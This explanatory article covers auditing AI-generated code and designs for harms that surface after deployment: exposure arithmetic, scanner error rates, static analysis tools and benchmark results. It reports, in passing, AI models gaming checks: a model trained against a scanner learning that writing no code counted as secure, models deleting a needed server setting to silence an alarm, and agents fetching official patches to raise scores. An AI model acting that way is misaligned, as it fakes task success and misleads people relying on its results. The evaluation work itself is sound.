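# Auditing AI-produced artifacts for harms that appear only after deployment

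## What counts as a harm that appears only after deployment, and how an audit is scored

An *artifact* is any finished thing that an AI system produces and someone else uses, such as a program, an interface design or a document. The AI model or agent that made it is the *generator*. An audit examines the artifact for harm it could do once people start to use it. Artifacts usually pass some check at delivery. For example, someone confirms that a program does what the client wanted, that a sign-up page works from start to finish, or that a leaflet is clear. A *latent harm* is already present in the artifact at that point but appears only with particular inputs, users, volumes of use or later changes.

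A search page for a shop's customer records might put whatever the visitor types straight into a database command. Searching for "Miller" works every time, but if a visitor types a fragment of database language, the page runs that too and may return the whole customer table. Programmers call this SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. In interface design, the equivalent might be a checkout page with paid insurance already ticked. It passes a test of whether a purchase goes through, but a customer in a hurry pays for insurance they never chose. Designs that steer users into choices against their own interests are called *dark patterns*, or deceptive design. In a document, the equivalent might be a hospital leaflet that gives the right dose of a drug for most adults but doesn't mention that people with kidney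 disease need less. Nearly every reader can follow it safely, but a patient with kidney disease may take too much.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until an input, its activation pattern, triggers it. According to the paper, most faults that remain in large programs after development are hard to reproduce because activation depends on a rare combination of the program's internal state and incoming requests. So a harm counts as latent only if the artifact contains a fault that an outside event can activate. If someone types a blackmail letter in a faultless text editor, the editor carries no latent harm. The fault may be deliberate, such as a back door, or accidental.

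A harm still counts if the artifact meets its specification. Avižienis and colleagues allow for service that complies with its specification but is unacceptable to its users. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise it only by its consequences. For example, the shop may well have asked for the insurance box to be ticked.

### Four triggers

Four things can turn a latent harm into a real one: hostile input, ordinary users who differ from the tester, volume of use, and later work built on the artifact. Security definitions often group accidents with attacks, though the two behave very differently in testing. The glossary in *SATE VI Report*, compiled by Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) for the US standards agency NIST, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could be "accidentally triggered or intentionally exploited".

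The rarity of an input in normal use gives no protection against attackers, because they search for damaging inputs. An attacker can work out in an afternoon an input that honest visitors would produce once in a billion sessions, and then repeat it at will. For hostile input, an auditor therefore needs to know whether a damaging input exists and how hard it is to find.

Even users with no bad intent differ from the tester in ways that can expose them to harm. They may have an apostrophe in their name, use a screen reader, or have a kidney disease that the leaflet omits. Such a user may be almost certain to encounter a harm that cannot occur in the tester's session, so repeating that session will not reveal it.

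Heavy use exposes harms in two ways. First, more sessions give a rare event more chances to occur. The next few paragraphs quantify this effect. Second, some faults appear only when many people use a system at once, because the load upsets its timing. For example, two customers might buy the last seat on a flight at the same instant and both get a ticket. Running sessions one at a time will not reveal this fault, no matter how many are run.

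Harm can also arise when later work builds on the artifact. For example, a second programmer or AI agent might call a function, wrongly believing that it checks permissions, or someone might copy a wrong figure from a report into a budget. The original artifact may have hurt nobody on its own, and the person who builds on it has usually stopped looking at it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that coding agents fail about twice as often on a request when it builds on a mistake nobody noticed.

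### Why volume matters

Suppose a fault has the same probability *p* of appearing in any one session, and that sessions are independent of each other. One session goes by without it with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* sessions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that it appears at least once is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the same expression for programs like those that control aircraft. They attribute the randomness only to the sequence of inputs the software receives, because software does not wear out and its faults are present from the start.

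If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it in 300 test sessions is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. In 100,000 sessions of real use of the same artifact, the chance is 99.995%, and the expected number of occurrences is ten. A team would need about 30,000 test sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault before release. If the team runs 300 sessions without seeing it, they can claim with 95% confidence only that it appears in fewer than about one session in a hundred. This upper limit is a hundred times the true rate in this example.

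The formula leans heavily on the constant *p*, as Butler and Finelli point out themselves. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the version for unequal probabilities, in which each session *i* has its own *p*ᵢ:

$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

The paper studies a language model's answers to queries, but its arithmetic also applies to finished programs and designs. So does its distinction between two reasons a test can miss a failure. Real use may differ in kind from the test, or there may simply be far more of it.

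An invented case shows how much the difference in kind can matter. One user in a hundred relies on a screen reader, and the fault occurs in one in a hundred of those users' sessions and in nobody else's. The overall rate is again one in 10,000, and 300 sessions by randomly chosen users again have a 3% chance of revealing the fault. That chance rises to 95% if all 300 sessions come from screen reader users and falls to zero if none do. These figures don't apply to an attacker, whose inputs are not a random sample.

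### Scoring a check

An audit consists of one or more checks, and a check, for the purpose of scoring it, either flags an artifact or passes it. It may be a program that examines code without running it (*static analysis*), an AI model with the task of finding faults in an artifact or of accepting or rejecting it (an *AI reviewer*), or an AI agent with a persona and a goal that operates an interface in place of a human tester (a *simulated user*). Its verdicts mean little until somebody compares them with the *ground truth*, the best available record of which artifacts are really harmful. These counts are invented:

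| | Really harmful | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Check passes it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 20 harmful artifacts that the check passes as safe are its *false negatives*. They are hard to catch because, at delivery, they look exactly like the 855 harmless artifacts that also passed.

*Recall* is the share of harmful artifacts that the check flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged artifacts that are harmful, here 30 of 125, or 24%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless artifacts that the check passes, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for any of these measures, because a check that passed every artifact without reading it would be right about 950 of 1,000, while this check is right about 885.

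Precision depends on how common harm is in the collection. If the same check is run on 500 harmful and 500 harmless artifacts, with the same recall and specificity, it flags 300 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones. Its precision rises from 24% to 86%, although the check has not improved. Delaitre and colleagues warn of this problem with artificial test sets, which contain equal numbers of flawed and sound examples, while flawed places are much rarer in real code. Recall and specificity do not depend on the mix in this way, although they can still differ between easy artificial cases and hard real ones.

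To sum up a check in one number, testers often use Youden's J, which comes from medical diagnosis:

$$J = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

In the table, J is 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. A perfect check scores 1. OWASP's *Benchmark*, a public test suite for security tools from a nonprofit software-security foundation, scores tools this way and explains the choice using deliberately useless tools. All of them score J = 0, because a tool that flags every line has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, one that reports nothing has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, and one that flips a coin gets 0.5 on both.

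J treats a point of recall and a point of specificity as equally valuable, so a check with 90% recall and 60% specificity also scores 0.5. On the 1,000 artifacts above, it would miss 5 harmful ones where the first check missed 20, and it would send 380 harmless ones to a human for review where the first sent 95. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a miss does, and the answer is surely different for a leaked customer table and a mildly pushy checkout page. It is worth asking for recall and specificity separately when someone reports only J, and for the number of harmful cases behind any recall figure. With only 50 such cases, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 45% to 74%.

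### Low recall and missing coverage

Recall doesn't show why a check missed some harms. Suppose that 30 of the 50 harmful artifacts contain SQL injection and the other 20 let users open records they have no permission to see. One check looks only for injection and finds all 30. Another looks for both faults and finds 18 of the injections and 12 of the permission faults. Both have an overall recall of 60%, but they differ in *coverage*, the range of harm types that a check could detect at all. The first misses every permission fault because it doesn't cover that type, while the second covers both types but misses 40% of each.

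The remedies differ. Another check of the second kind, with the same 60% recall, would catch 60% of what the first run missed, provided the two do not tend to fail on the same cases. Two checkers' *error correlation* is the degree to which they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Adding injection checkers will never turn up a permission fault, however good or independent they are. Gaps in coverage can also be missing from the score. If the ground truth includes only injection flaws, the injection checker gets a recall of 100% and the 20 permission faults are not counted.

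In *Evaluating Bug Finders* (2015), Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues separate the two measures for tools that search source code. They count a CWE type as covered if the tool correctly reports at least one instance of it. A tool that does this for two of the five types in a group covers 40% of the group, no matter how many other instances it misses. In their view, no such tool can cover certain weaknesses, notably design faults, because recognising them takes knowledge that the code does not contain.

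According to the same paper, ideal test material would be large, resemble real software and come with a complete list of its faults, but no such material exists. Testers can have any two of these properties. Ordinary production software is large and realistic, but nobody knows all its faults, so nobody can compute recall on it. Waiting for real use to reveal the faults is also unreliable. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that the true labels for deployed AI systems may come late or not at all, and there is little reason to expect the faults in a leaflet or a checkout page to come to light more reliably.

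Even a complete list requires decisions about what counts as a harm. OWASP includes test programs with an unsafely built database command that only ever receives fixed, harmless text. It labels them harmless because no attacker can reach the weakness, but some toolmakers would rather report them. Their position is reasonable if later changes count as a trigger, since an attacker could exploit the weakness once someone replaced the fixed text with input from a search box. Flagging such a program lowers a tool's precision if the ground truth labels the program harmless, but raises its recall if the program is labeled harmful.

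### Why passing functional tests says little about harm

The most common check at delivery is the functional test, which confirms that an artifact does its job. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes functional tests, which check required behaviour on valid inputs, from security tests, which use adversarial input to try to trigger a particular weakness. The customer-search page passes any number of functional tests that enter "Miller" and check that Miller is returned. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that security flaws often occur in functionally correct programs, where functional testing alone has trouble detecting them.

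A functional test suite has very narrow coverage because its author chose the inputs to represent intended use, and most triggers of latent harm fall outside that use. Rerunning the same tests does not help find a fault that depends on the input. A suite of 40 fixed tests that runs on every change for a year may execute thousands of times, but *N* in the exposure formula stays at 40 for such a fault.

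Detecting the harm requires a separate *harm test*, an executable check for whether a specified bad outcome has occurred, such as a stranger's record appearing on the screen. Harm tests can also mislead when used alone. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) observes that a program that returns a constant or drops the requested operation may never reach the vulnerable step. Such a program would pass every security test and be useless, so the figure to look for is the share of artifacts that pass both kinds of test.

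## Finding flaws by static analysis

Static analysis is often the first check run on generated code, and sometimes the only one. The analyser reports every place in a program that matches one of its rules. It needs no test inputs, so it suits large volumes of code. The reliability of a clean report depends on which flaws the rules can describe and how often they miss them.

### From code to alarm

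The shop's customer-search page might contain these three lines of Python:

```python
name = request.args.get("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes what the visitor typed, the second pastes it into a database command, and the third runs the command.

An analyser first parses the text into a *syntax tree*, in which every statement or expression is a node with its parts beneath it. The second line becomes an assignment, with the variable `query` on one side and a joining operation on the other. The joining operation has two fixed strings and the variable `name` beneath it. A rule can already match this shape, but it cannot determine where `name` came from, because the tree records only how the code is written.

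To trace where values come from, the analyser builds a *data-flow graph*. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, the manual page for its CodeQL analyser, defines the nodes of this graph as the parts of a program that carry values at run time. The edges show where a value may go next. An `if` statement appears in the tree but not in the graph, because it carries no value. In the example, one edge leads from the visitor's input to `name` and another from `query` to the database call. The joining step between them needs special treatment because it changes the value from "Miller" to a whole command. *Taint tracking* adds edges for such steps, so that anything derived from untrusted input also counts as untrusted.

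The analyser then searches the graph for a path from a *source*, where outside data enters, to a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. The CodeQL rule in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* reports any database command built from user-provided data without enough cleaning. CodeQL flags the three lines above because they contain such a path. A safer version keeps the command fixed and passes `name` to the database separately, as a value to search for. CodeQL doesn't flag this version because the visitor's text never becomes part of the command.

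CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit differ mainly in how far they take this process. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, CodeQL turns the whole codebase into a database containing its syntax tree, data-flow graph and control-flow graph, then runs queries on it. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, builds a syntax tree for each file and runs its checks on the nodes. Its SQL-injection check, *B608*, looks for code that assembles strings resembling database commands from pieces. It would flag the second line even if `name` were always "Miller", and it rates such findings as low confidence by default.

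Semgrep, whose rules resemble the code they match, comes between the two. Suppose a programmer moves the second line into a helper function in another file. CodeQL can still connect the visitor's text to the database call. A taint rule in the free edition of Semgrep can't, because that edition limits taint analysis to a single function. The company warns that in security work the free edition "will miss many true positives". Its paid product follows data across files. Bandit still flags the helper because it only matches the string.

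A crude tool sometimes flags a flaw that a more sophisticated one misses. In a public support thread, GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user asks why CodeQL passes code that Bandit flags. The reply explains that CodeQL needs a path from user input to the execution of the command, and this code only creates and returns a string. Many generated snippets also stop before the command is executed, and the flaw becomes exploitable only when somebody connects them to a web page.

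Data-flow analysis reports some false flows and misses some real ones. *ZeroFalse* (2025) notes that analysers often treat every path through the code as possible to avoid missing anything, and therefore report flows that can never happen. They miss real flows when the data-flow graph has gaps. GitHub lists several causes of these gaps, including library functions whose source code is unavailable, calls whose target is decided at run time, and separate variables that point to the same data.

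### A flaw that no general rule describes

SQL injection suits this method because the dangerous operation is the same in every program, which is not true of permission faults. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fault in OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. One page let any logged-in user amend a patient's record, even if their job didn't give them that right. The fix adds a check that blocks the request unless the user has permission to make amendments.

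A search for dangerous data flows does not help here, because text travels from a form to the database in both the faulty and fixed versions. The versions differ in who is allowed to send that text.

One could instead write a rule that every page of this kind must call OpenEMR's permission function. The faulty page would pass because it already calls that function, with a different permission, to decide how to display the form. The right permission appears in another file, where it controls whether a panel is visible, and two neighbouring pages have no check at all. Somebody who knows the clinic's policy could write a precise rule for this page, but the rule would be useless in any other project. Yu and colleagues built an analysis that traces the request from its form to the database and retrieves the relevant check along the way. This shows a reviewer the right line, but the reviewer still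 has to recognise it as the policy for this page.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) lists missing authorisation checks, flaws in business logic and flaws that depend on run-time behaviour as things that pattern-based rules cannot detect. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that the tools repeatedly target well-known problems such as SQL injection and buffer overflows, and neglect areas such as insecure design and misconfiguration.

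A scan that finds nothing is hard to interpret, even when the scanner has a rule for the weakness. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, used CodeQL to search Python code from seven AI tools for 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six of them, and it had no query for three of those six. The researchers used GPT-4o to check for all six instead. The six included missing authentication and SQL injection, and CodeQL does have a rule for SQL injection. CodeQL would have reported nothing whether the snippets were free of SQL injection or only lacked the source or sink that the rule needs.

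### A hand-labelled test on 1,080 samples

Measuring how often scanners are wrong about generated code requires people to read the code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, did this for 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The samples came from 108 tasks, each repeated ten times, and the model criticised and revised its own code before submitting it. Each task was designed to elicit one particular mistake from the CWE list, and the reviewers checked only for that mistake. One reviewer read every sample. A second independently read one sample per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

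The reviewers found 39% of the samples vulnerable and 61% secure. Semgrep passed 60% as secure, which looks excellent, and CodeQL passed 80%. But Semgrep's recall was only 0.54 and its precision 0.52, while CodeQL's were 0.34 and 0.67. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Vulnerable, flagged | Vulnerable, passed | Secure, flagged | Secure, passed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
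| Semgrep | 227 | 194 | 210 | 449 | 37% |
| CodeQL | 143 | 278 | 70 | 589 | 32% |

Semgrep missed 194 vulnerable samples and flagged 210 secure ones. These errors almost cancel in the total, so it flagged 437 samples, close to the 421 that were vulnerable. A scanner that flagged 40% of samples at random would have matched the overall share of vulnerable samples just as well, but it would have been wrong about 48% of them all. A scanner that flagged nothing would have been wrong about 39%, barely more than Semgrep.

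The paper reports that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's were correct, but its recall and precision figures imply about 63% and 68%. Either way, each scanner was wrong about a third of the time or somewhat more. Their Youden's J scores are nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.23, and the main difference between them is that CodeQL raises fewer alarms.

Both scanners missed a flaw in code that GPT-4o frequently offered as secure. The code was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, and it checked the address against a text pattern. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass the check but lead to evil.com, because a browser reads everything before the @ as a login name. Since the code did contain a check, a rule could detect the flaw only by accounting for how web addresses work.

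The study covers one language and one model, which is now old, and ten answers to the same task are not independent evidence. The study also did not judge flags for weaknesses other than the target, so a "secure" sample may have had another flaw. I would not expect the exact recall figures to hold elsewhere, and measurements on other code have produced different ones.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

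If a scanner's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Let *f* be the share of samples that the scanner flags and *π* the share that are really vulnerable. The flags come partly from vulnerable samples, at a rate equal to recall, and partly from secure ones, at a rate of one minus specificity:

$$f = \text{recall}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

Solving for *π* gives the true rate:

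$$\pi = \frac{f+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. CodeQL flagged 20% of Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, and the counts above put its specificity at about 0.89. The formula gives (0.20 + 0.89 − 1)/(0.34 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.09/0.23, or about 39%, which is what the human reviewers found. This only checks the arithmetic, since the error rates came from the same labels. The formula is useful when a team labels a random part of a large collection by hand, measures recall and specificity there, and uses them to correct the flag rate for the rest.

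The denominator is Youden's J, and when it is small, the correction magnifies errors in the inputs. With a J of 0.23, raising the flag rate by one percentage point raises the estimate by more than four. The same 20% flag rate would imply a true rate of 30% if CodeQL's specificity were 0.86 instead of 0.89, and 46% if it were 0.92.

The correction fails when a tool flags vulnerable and sound code at nearly the same rate. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested Semgrep on nearly 20,000 cases of C and C++ code, some vulnerable and some already fixed. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. The denominator, which is the difference between these two rates, is then about −0.014, and flag rates of 46%, 47% and 48% would be corrected to 139%, 66% and −7%. A fix often changes only a few lines, so patterns elsewhere in the code probably trigger the same rules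 before and after it. This makes the test harsh, but an auditor checking whether a repair worked has to make the same comparison.

Borrowing error rates from another study is risky too. The next table compares flag rates with the share of code that was harmful according to an independent ground truth. The rows from Lunghi and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues include only programs that passed their functional tests or, in RiskyPy, that an AI judge considered functional.

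| Study and test set | Scanner | Flagged | Harmful | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 20% | 39% | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 40% | 39% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Semgrep or Bandit | 3.5% | 62% | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | Semgrep or Bandit | 34% | 41% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Semgrep or Bandit | 90% | 46% | 0.94 | 0.48 |
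| Yu and colleagues | CodeQL and Joern | 52% | 76% | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The three rows from Lunghi and colleagues are the most instructive because they use the same scanners and generator (DeepSeek-V4.1-flash) on different sets of tasks, yet recall ranges from 0.04 to 0.94. The set with the fewest flags has the most insecure code. RiskyPy's high recall is expected because its designers kept only tasks where a scanner had flagged a trial solution. Its ground truth is also the weakest of the three, since it comes from an AI judge, while SecEvalPlus uses security tests and BaxBench uses live attacks. The two human experts who helped validate that judge agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs.

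Applying CodeQL's error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari to the 52% flag rate in the last row would make the formula return 178%. The two measurements use different code, queries and definitions of harm. The mistake is obvious only because the result is above 100%, and a wrong answer of 60% would have looked plausible.

### Scanner-only vulnerability rates

Many published figures for the security of AI-written code are flag rates. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine 2025 studies of secure code generation and found that eight used static analysers to evaluate the code, four of them without any manual inspection. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025), for example, compared the C and C++ output of ten models by running three scanners on it. *SecDrift* (2026) also counts a program as vulnerable if Bandit or Semgrep reports anything. But it states plainly that its "vulnerability rate" is a flag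 rate and does not establish that anyone could exploit the code, a caveat that would improve many other papers.

The most widely quoted figures come from Veracode, a company that sells security scanning. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports that models introduced a risky vulnerability in 44% of code-generation tasks, and that the average pass rate of 56% has hardly changed since the first report. In the test, as Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes it, models complete 80 short functions in four languages, designed around four types of weakness, and Veracode's own scanner checks the results. Veracode benefits from a high failure rate, because it sells the scanner and concludes that customers should build scanning into their work. That doesn't mean 44% is too high, because any vulnerabilities the scanner misses lower the figure.

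Converting the 44% into a rate of real vulnerabilities would require the scanner's recall and specificity on these tasks. Semgrep's error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari would give a real rate of 55%. CodeQL's would give an impossible 143%, so Veracode's scanner cannot have the same error rates here as CodeQL had in their study. A scanner with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would flag 44% of the samples if only 23% were vulnerable. Veracode's scanner may well be more accurate than any of these, since the test uses short functions and weaknesses that scanners commonly cover.

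The average also depends heavily on the choice of weaknesses. In the 2026 report, models pass 87% of the time on cryptographic algorithms and 83% on SQL injection, but 15% on cross-site scripting (letting an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser) and 12% on log injection (letting an attacker forge entries in a program's log). Adding two more weaknesses like the first pair would have produced a much higher average. Veracode attributes the low scores to the difficulty of tracing data through a program. That may be right, but a scanner that treats every value entering a short function as unsafe would also produce low scores. Labeling a few hundred of the flagged functions by hand would help distinguish between these explanations.

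Checking the code that a scanner flags is an easy first step, but it finds only some of the flaws. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) had an expert check flagged code and found a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. Multiplying precision by the flag rate gives a lower bound on the true rate of flawed code. For CodeQL on Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, with a precision of 67% and a flag rate of 20%, the lower bound would be 13%, while the true rate was 39%. Finding the remaining flaws requires reading code that the scanner passed.

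Scanner-only studies mostly compare models, and those comparisons are reliable only if the scanner's errors affect all models alike. Yu and colleagues tested a similar assumption by ranking 13 ways of supplying a model with project code, first by scanner alarms and then by whether working attacks succeeded. The two rankings agreed only moderately (a Kendall correlation of 0.56), with roughly a fifth of the pairs in a different order. Scanner alarms gave better rankings to methods whose code contained defensive-looking patterns. Veracode's claim of a flat trend has the same weakness, because it depends on the scanner having the same error rates for a 2026 model's code as for a 2024 model's.

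That assumption is less reliable when developers use scanners to improve their generators. Lunghi and colleagues fed alerts back to three models in four ways. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and that the independent judge rated secure rose significantly in only two. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used an Amazon scanner as part of the reward when training a model, and the model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. They changed the reward to close that loophole. Subtler loopholes are harder to notice, so a scanner that helped train a generator is a poor choice for auditing it.

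### The case for scanning anyway

Despite these limits, scanners are useful because they are fast and repeatable. By sending code in batches, Liu and colleagues analysed thousands of snippets in under a minute, while a person needs minutes for one. The same version of a scanner with the same rules also gives the same result for the same code, so a team can rescan after every change and catch any dangerous path the change introduced.

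The best argument for static analysis is that it can examine code that no test runs. Suppose the shop's injection flaw sits in a branch that handles an old export format, which one visitor in a million requests. Ordinary test sessions would almost never reach it. A data-flow analysis examines that branch as readily as the main one because it treats every path as possible, the same assumption that causes its false alarms. GitHub also recommends CodeQL for *variant analysis*, in which an engineer turns one known flaw into a query and searches many codebases for similar ones. This is one of the best next steps after finding a bad pattern by hand.

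False alarms cause problems, especially when an AI model acts on them. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, the models removed that setting in 79 of 83 cases, making the server unreachable, even though their instructions gave the task priority. Someone has to check each alarm against what the program is meant to do.

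A clean static analysis report is weaker evidence than an alarm. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, a CodeQL alarm raised the chance that a sample was vulnerable from 39% to 67%, which easily justifies a closer look. A clean report lowered that chance only from 39% to 32%.

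## Running generated code against attacks and side-effect tests

An execution-based audit runs the program and records what it does. To audit the shop's customer-search page, an auditor would run it in a *container*, a sealed-off environment with its own files and no connection to real systems, and fill its database with invented customers. A functional test, or *task test*, then searches for "Miller". A separate harm test tries SQL injection in the same container and checks whether anyone else's record appears. Afterwards the auditor discards the container so damage from one test can't affect the next.

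If an attack succeeds, the auditor has an input that anyone can replay to reproduce the harm, such as a leak of the customer table. This is much better evidence than a scanner alarm. A failed attack is weaker evidence because it covers only the inputs someone thought to try, in an environment that may lack the conditions the harm needs.

### Attacking code that scanners have passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) looked for working attacks on Python code that scanners had not flagged. They started with 1,355 samples and excluded the 701 that Bandit or Semgrep had flagged. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, then read each of the remaining 654 samples five times. The agent had to look up the official CWE definition before reporting a weakness, and the researchers counted only weaknesses reported in at least three of the five readings.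 This produced 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 samples.

A second agent, running on the same model, tried to confirm each suspected weakness. It looked up real examples of the weakness, wrote a script to attack the code, and ran the script in a container with no network access and 256 MB of memory. It could revise the script after seeing the output. A crash counted as proof only if crashing was the suspected weakness. To confirm path traversal, for example, the script had to access a file outside the permitted folder. The agent made five separate attempts to confirm each weakness, and at least three had to succeed.

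The agent confirmed 120 of the 394 suspicions and partly confirmed another 20. It failed to trigger 208 and could not properly test 46. The confirmed flaws were in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654 that the scanners had passed. Including partial confirmations raises this to 95 files, or 14.5%.

That percentage may underestimate how much scanner-approved code is exploitable. The second agent never attacked the 419 files in which the first agent suspected nothing, and some attacks need a network or another service that the container did not provide.

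The number of confirmed flaws could also be too high. One small model both proposed the flaws and judged whether they were real, and no human checked its verdicts. It confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers, which make up nearly a quarter of the total. As Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge, proving such a flaw often meant little more than showing that the code used an ordinary random-number generator, which was why the model had suspected a flaw. Whether an attacker could exploit it depends on what the numbers protect.

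The choice of code matters even more. Of the 120 confirmed flaws, 106 came from RedCode, a benchmark of adversarial scenarios for coding agents. In SecurityEval, a hand-curated set of programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. The study shows that code can pass two scanners and still be open to attack, but it shows little about how often this happens with code from an ordinary programming assistant.

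The scanners had gaps in both coverage and recall. Neither reported weak password hashing or missing authorisation checks anywhere in the collection, though the agent confirmed nine cases of the first and six of the second. Bandit reported path traversal in some files, but the agent confirmed seven more cases in files that had passed.

Running attacks is slow. The scanners processed the whole collection in 77 seconds, while the two agents took almost 29 hours. It makes sense to scan everything first and save attacks for code where a break-in would do serious harm.

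### Security tests from real vulnerabilities

A model is less able to mark its own work if the security tests come from someone who has already fixed the flaw. This is the idea behind SusVibes, a benchmark first released in December 2025. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built it from vulnerabilities that human programmers had introduced into open-source Python projects and later repaired. (*Vibe coding* means describing the software you want to an AI agent and accepting the result with little review.)

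Each task is built from a past fix for a vulnerability that came with tests for it. The researchers take the version of the project from just before the fix and have an AI agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent writes a request for that feature without mentioning security, and the agent under test must write the feature again. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. The project's existing tests check whether the feature works, and the tests from the fix check whether the vulnerability has returned.

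Zhao and colleagues check every task by running its functional and security tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail both sets of tests. The old, vulnerable version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both. Human reviewers also rewrote any security tests that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Semgrep could not distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code.

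The final benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The most capable agent in the original experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet in a framework called SWE-agent, wrote a working feature in 57.0% of tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions worked and passed the security tests, so 79% of the working solutions failed them.

One of those solutions was a password check for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent's function returned immediately if an account existed but had no usable password, while Django took measurably longer to respond if the username did not exist. An attacker could time the responses to find out which accounts were real and then target their owners. The secure version runs a dummy password check so that both cases take the same amount of time. Login tests would not reveal the difference, because both versions accept and reject the same passwords.

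*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on SusVibes. The table gives averages over three agent frameworks. The frameworks in the first row differ slightly from those in the others.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Zhao and colleagues) | 50.5% | 9.8% | 81% |
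| GPT-5.4 mini (Le and colleagues) | 44.1% | 12.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (Le and colleagues) | 68.8% | 20.3% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Le and colleagues) | 62.5% | 19.0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Le and colleagues) | 81.9% | 20.8% | 75% |

The newer full-size models produce about twice as many secure solutions as Claude 4 Sonnet did, mostly because more of their solutions work. A working solution is still insecure at least 70% of the time. In its best framework, GPT-5.4 completed 93.0% of tasks but produced secure solutions for only 28.5%, so someone relying on the functional tests would have accepted many vulnerable features. Stronger models released since then may have different rates.

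Some agents may also have found the official repairs online, since these are public. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *SecureVibe* that their agents frequently searched online for the original patch, so they forbade online retrieval through git, a tool programmers use to share code. An agent that copies the official repair gets a better security score than it would earn on a new feature, where there is nothing to copy.

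Results are much better on CWEval, a benchmark that also has separate functional and security tests. It contains 119 small tasks in five programming languages. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on 97 of them. The share of working programs that failed a security test ranged from 13.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 35.6% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On another benchmark, SecCodeBench, the range for the same six models was 42.6% to 61.3%.

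GPT-5.4 mini wrote code that was both working and secure in 61% of CWEval tasks, before any feedback, but in only 12% of SusVibes tasks, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure. Task size probably explains much of the gap. A reference solution averages about ten lines in CWEval and more than 170 in SusVibes, where an agent also has to work out what the rest of the project requires.

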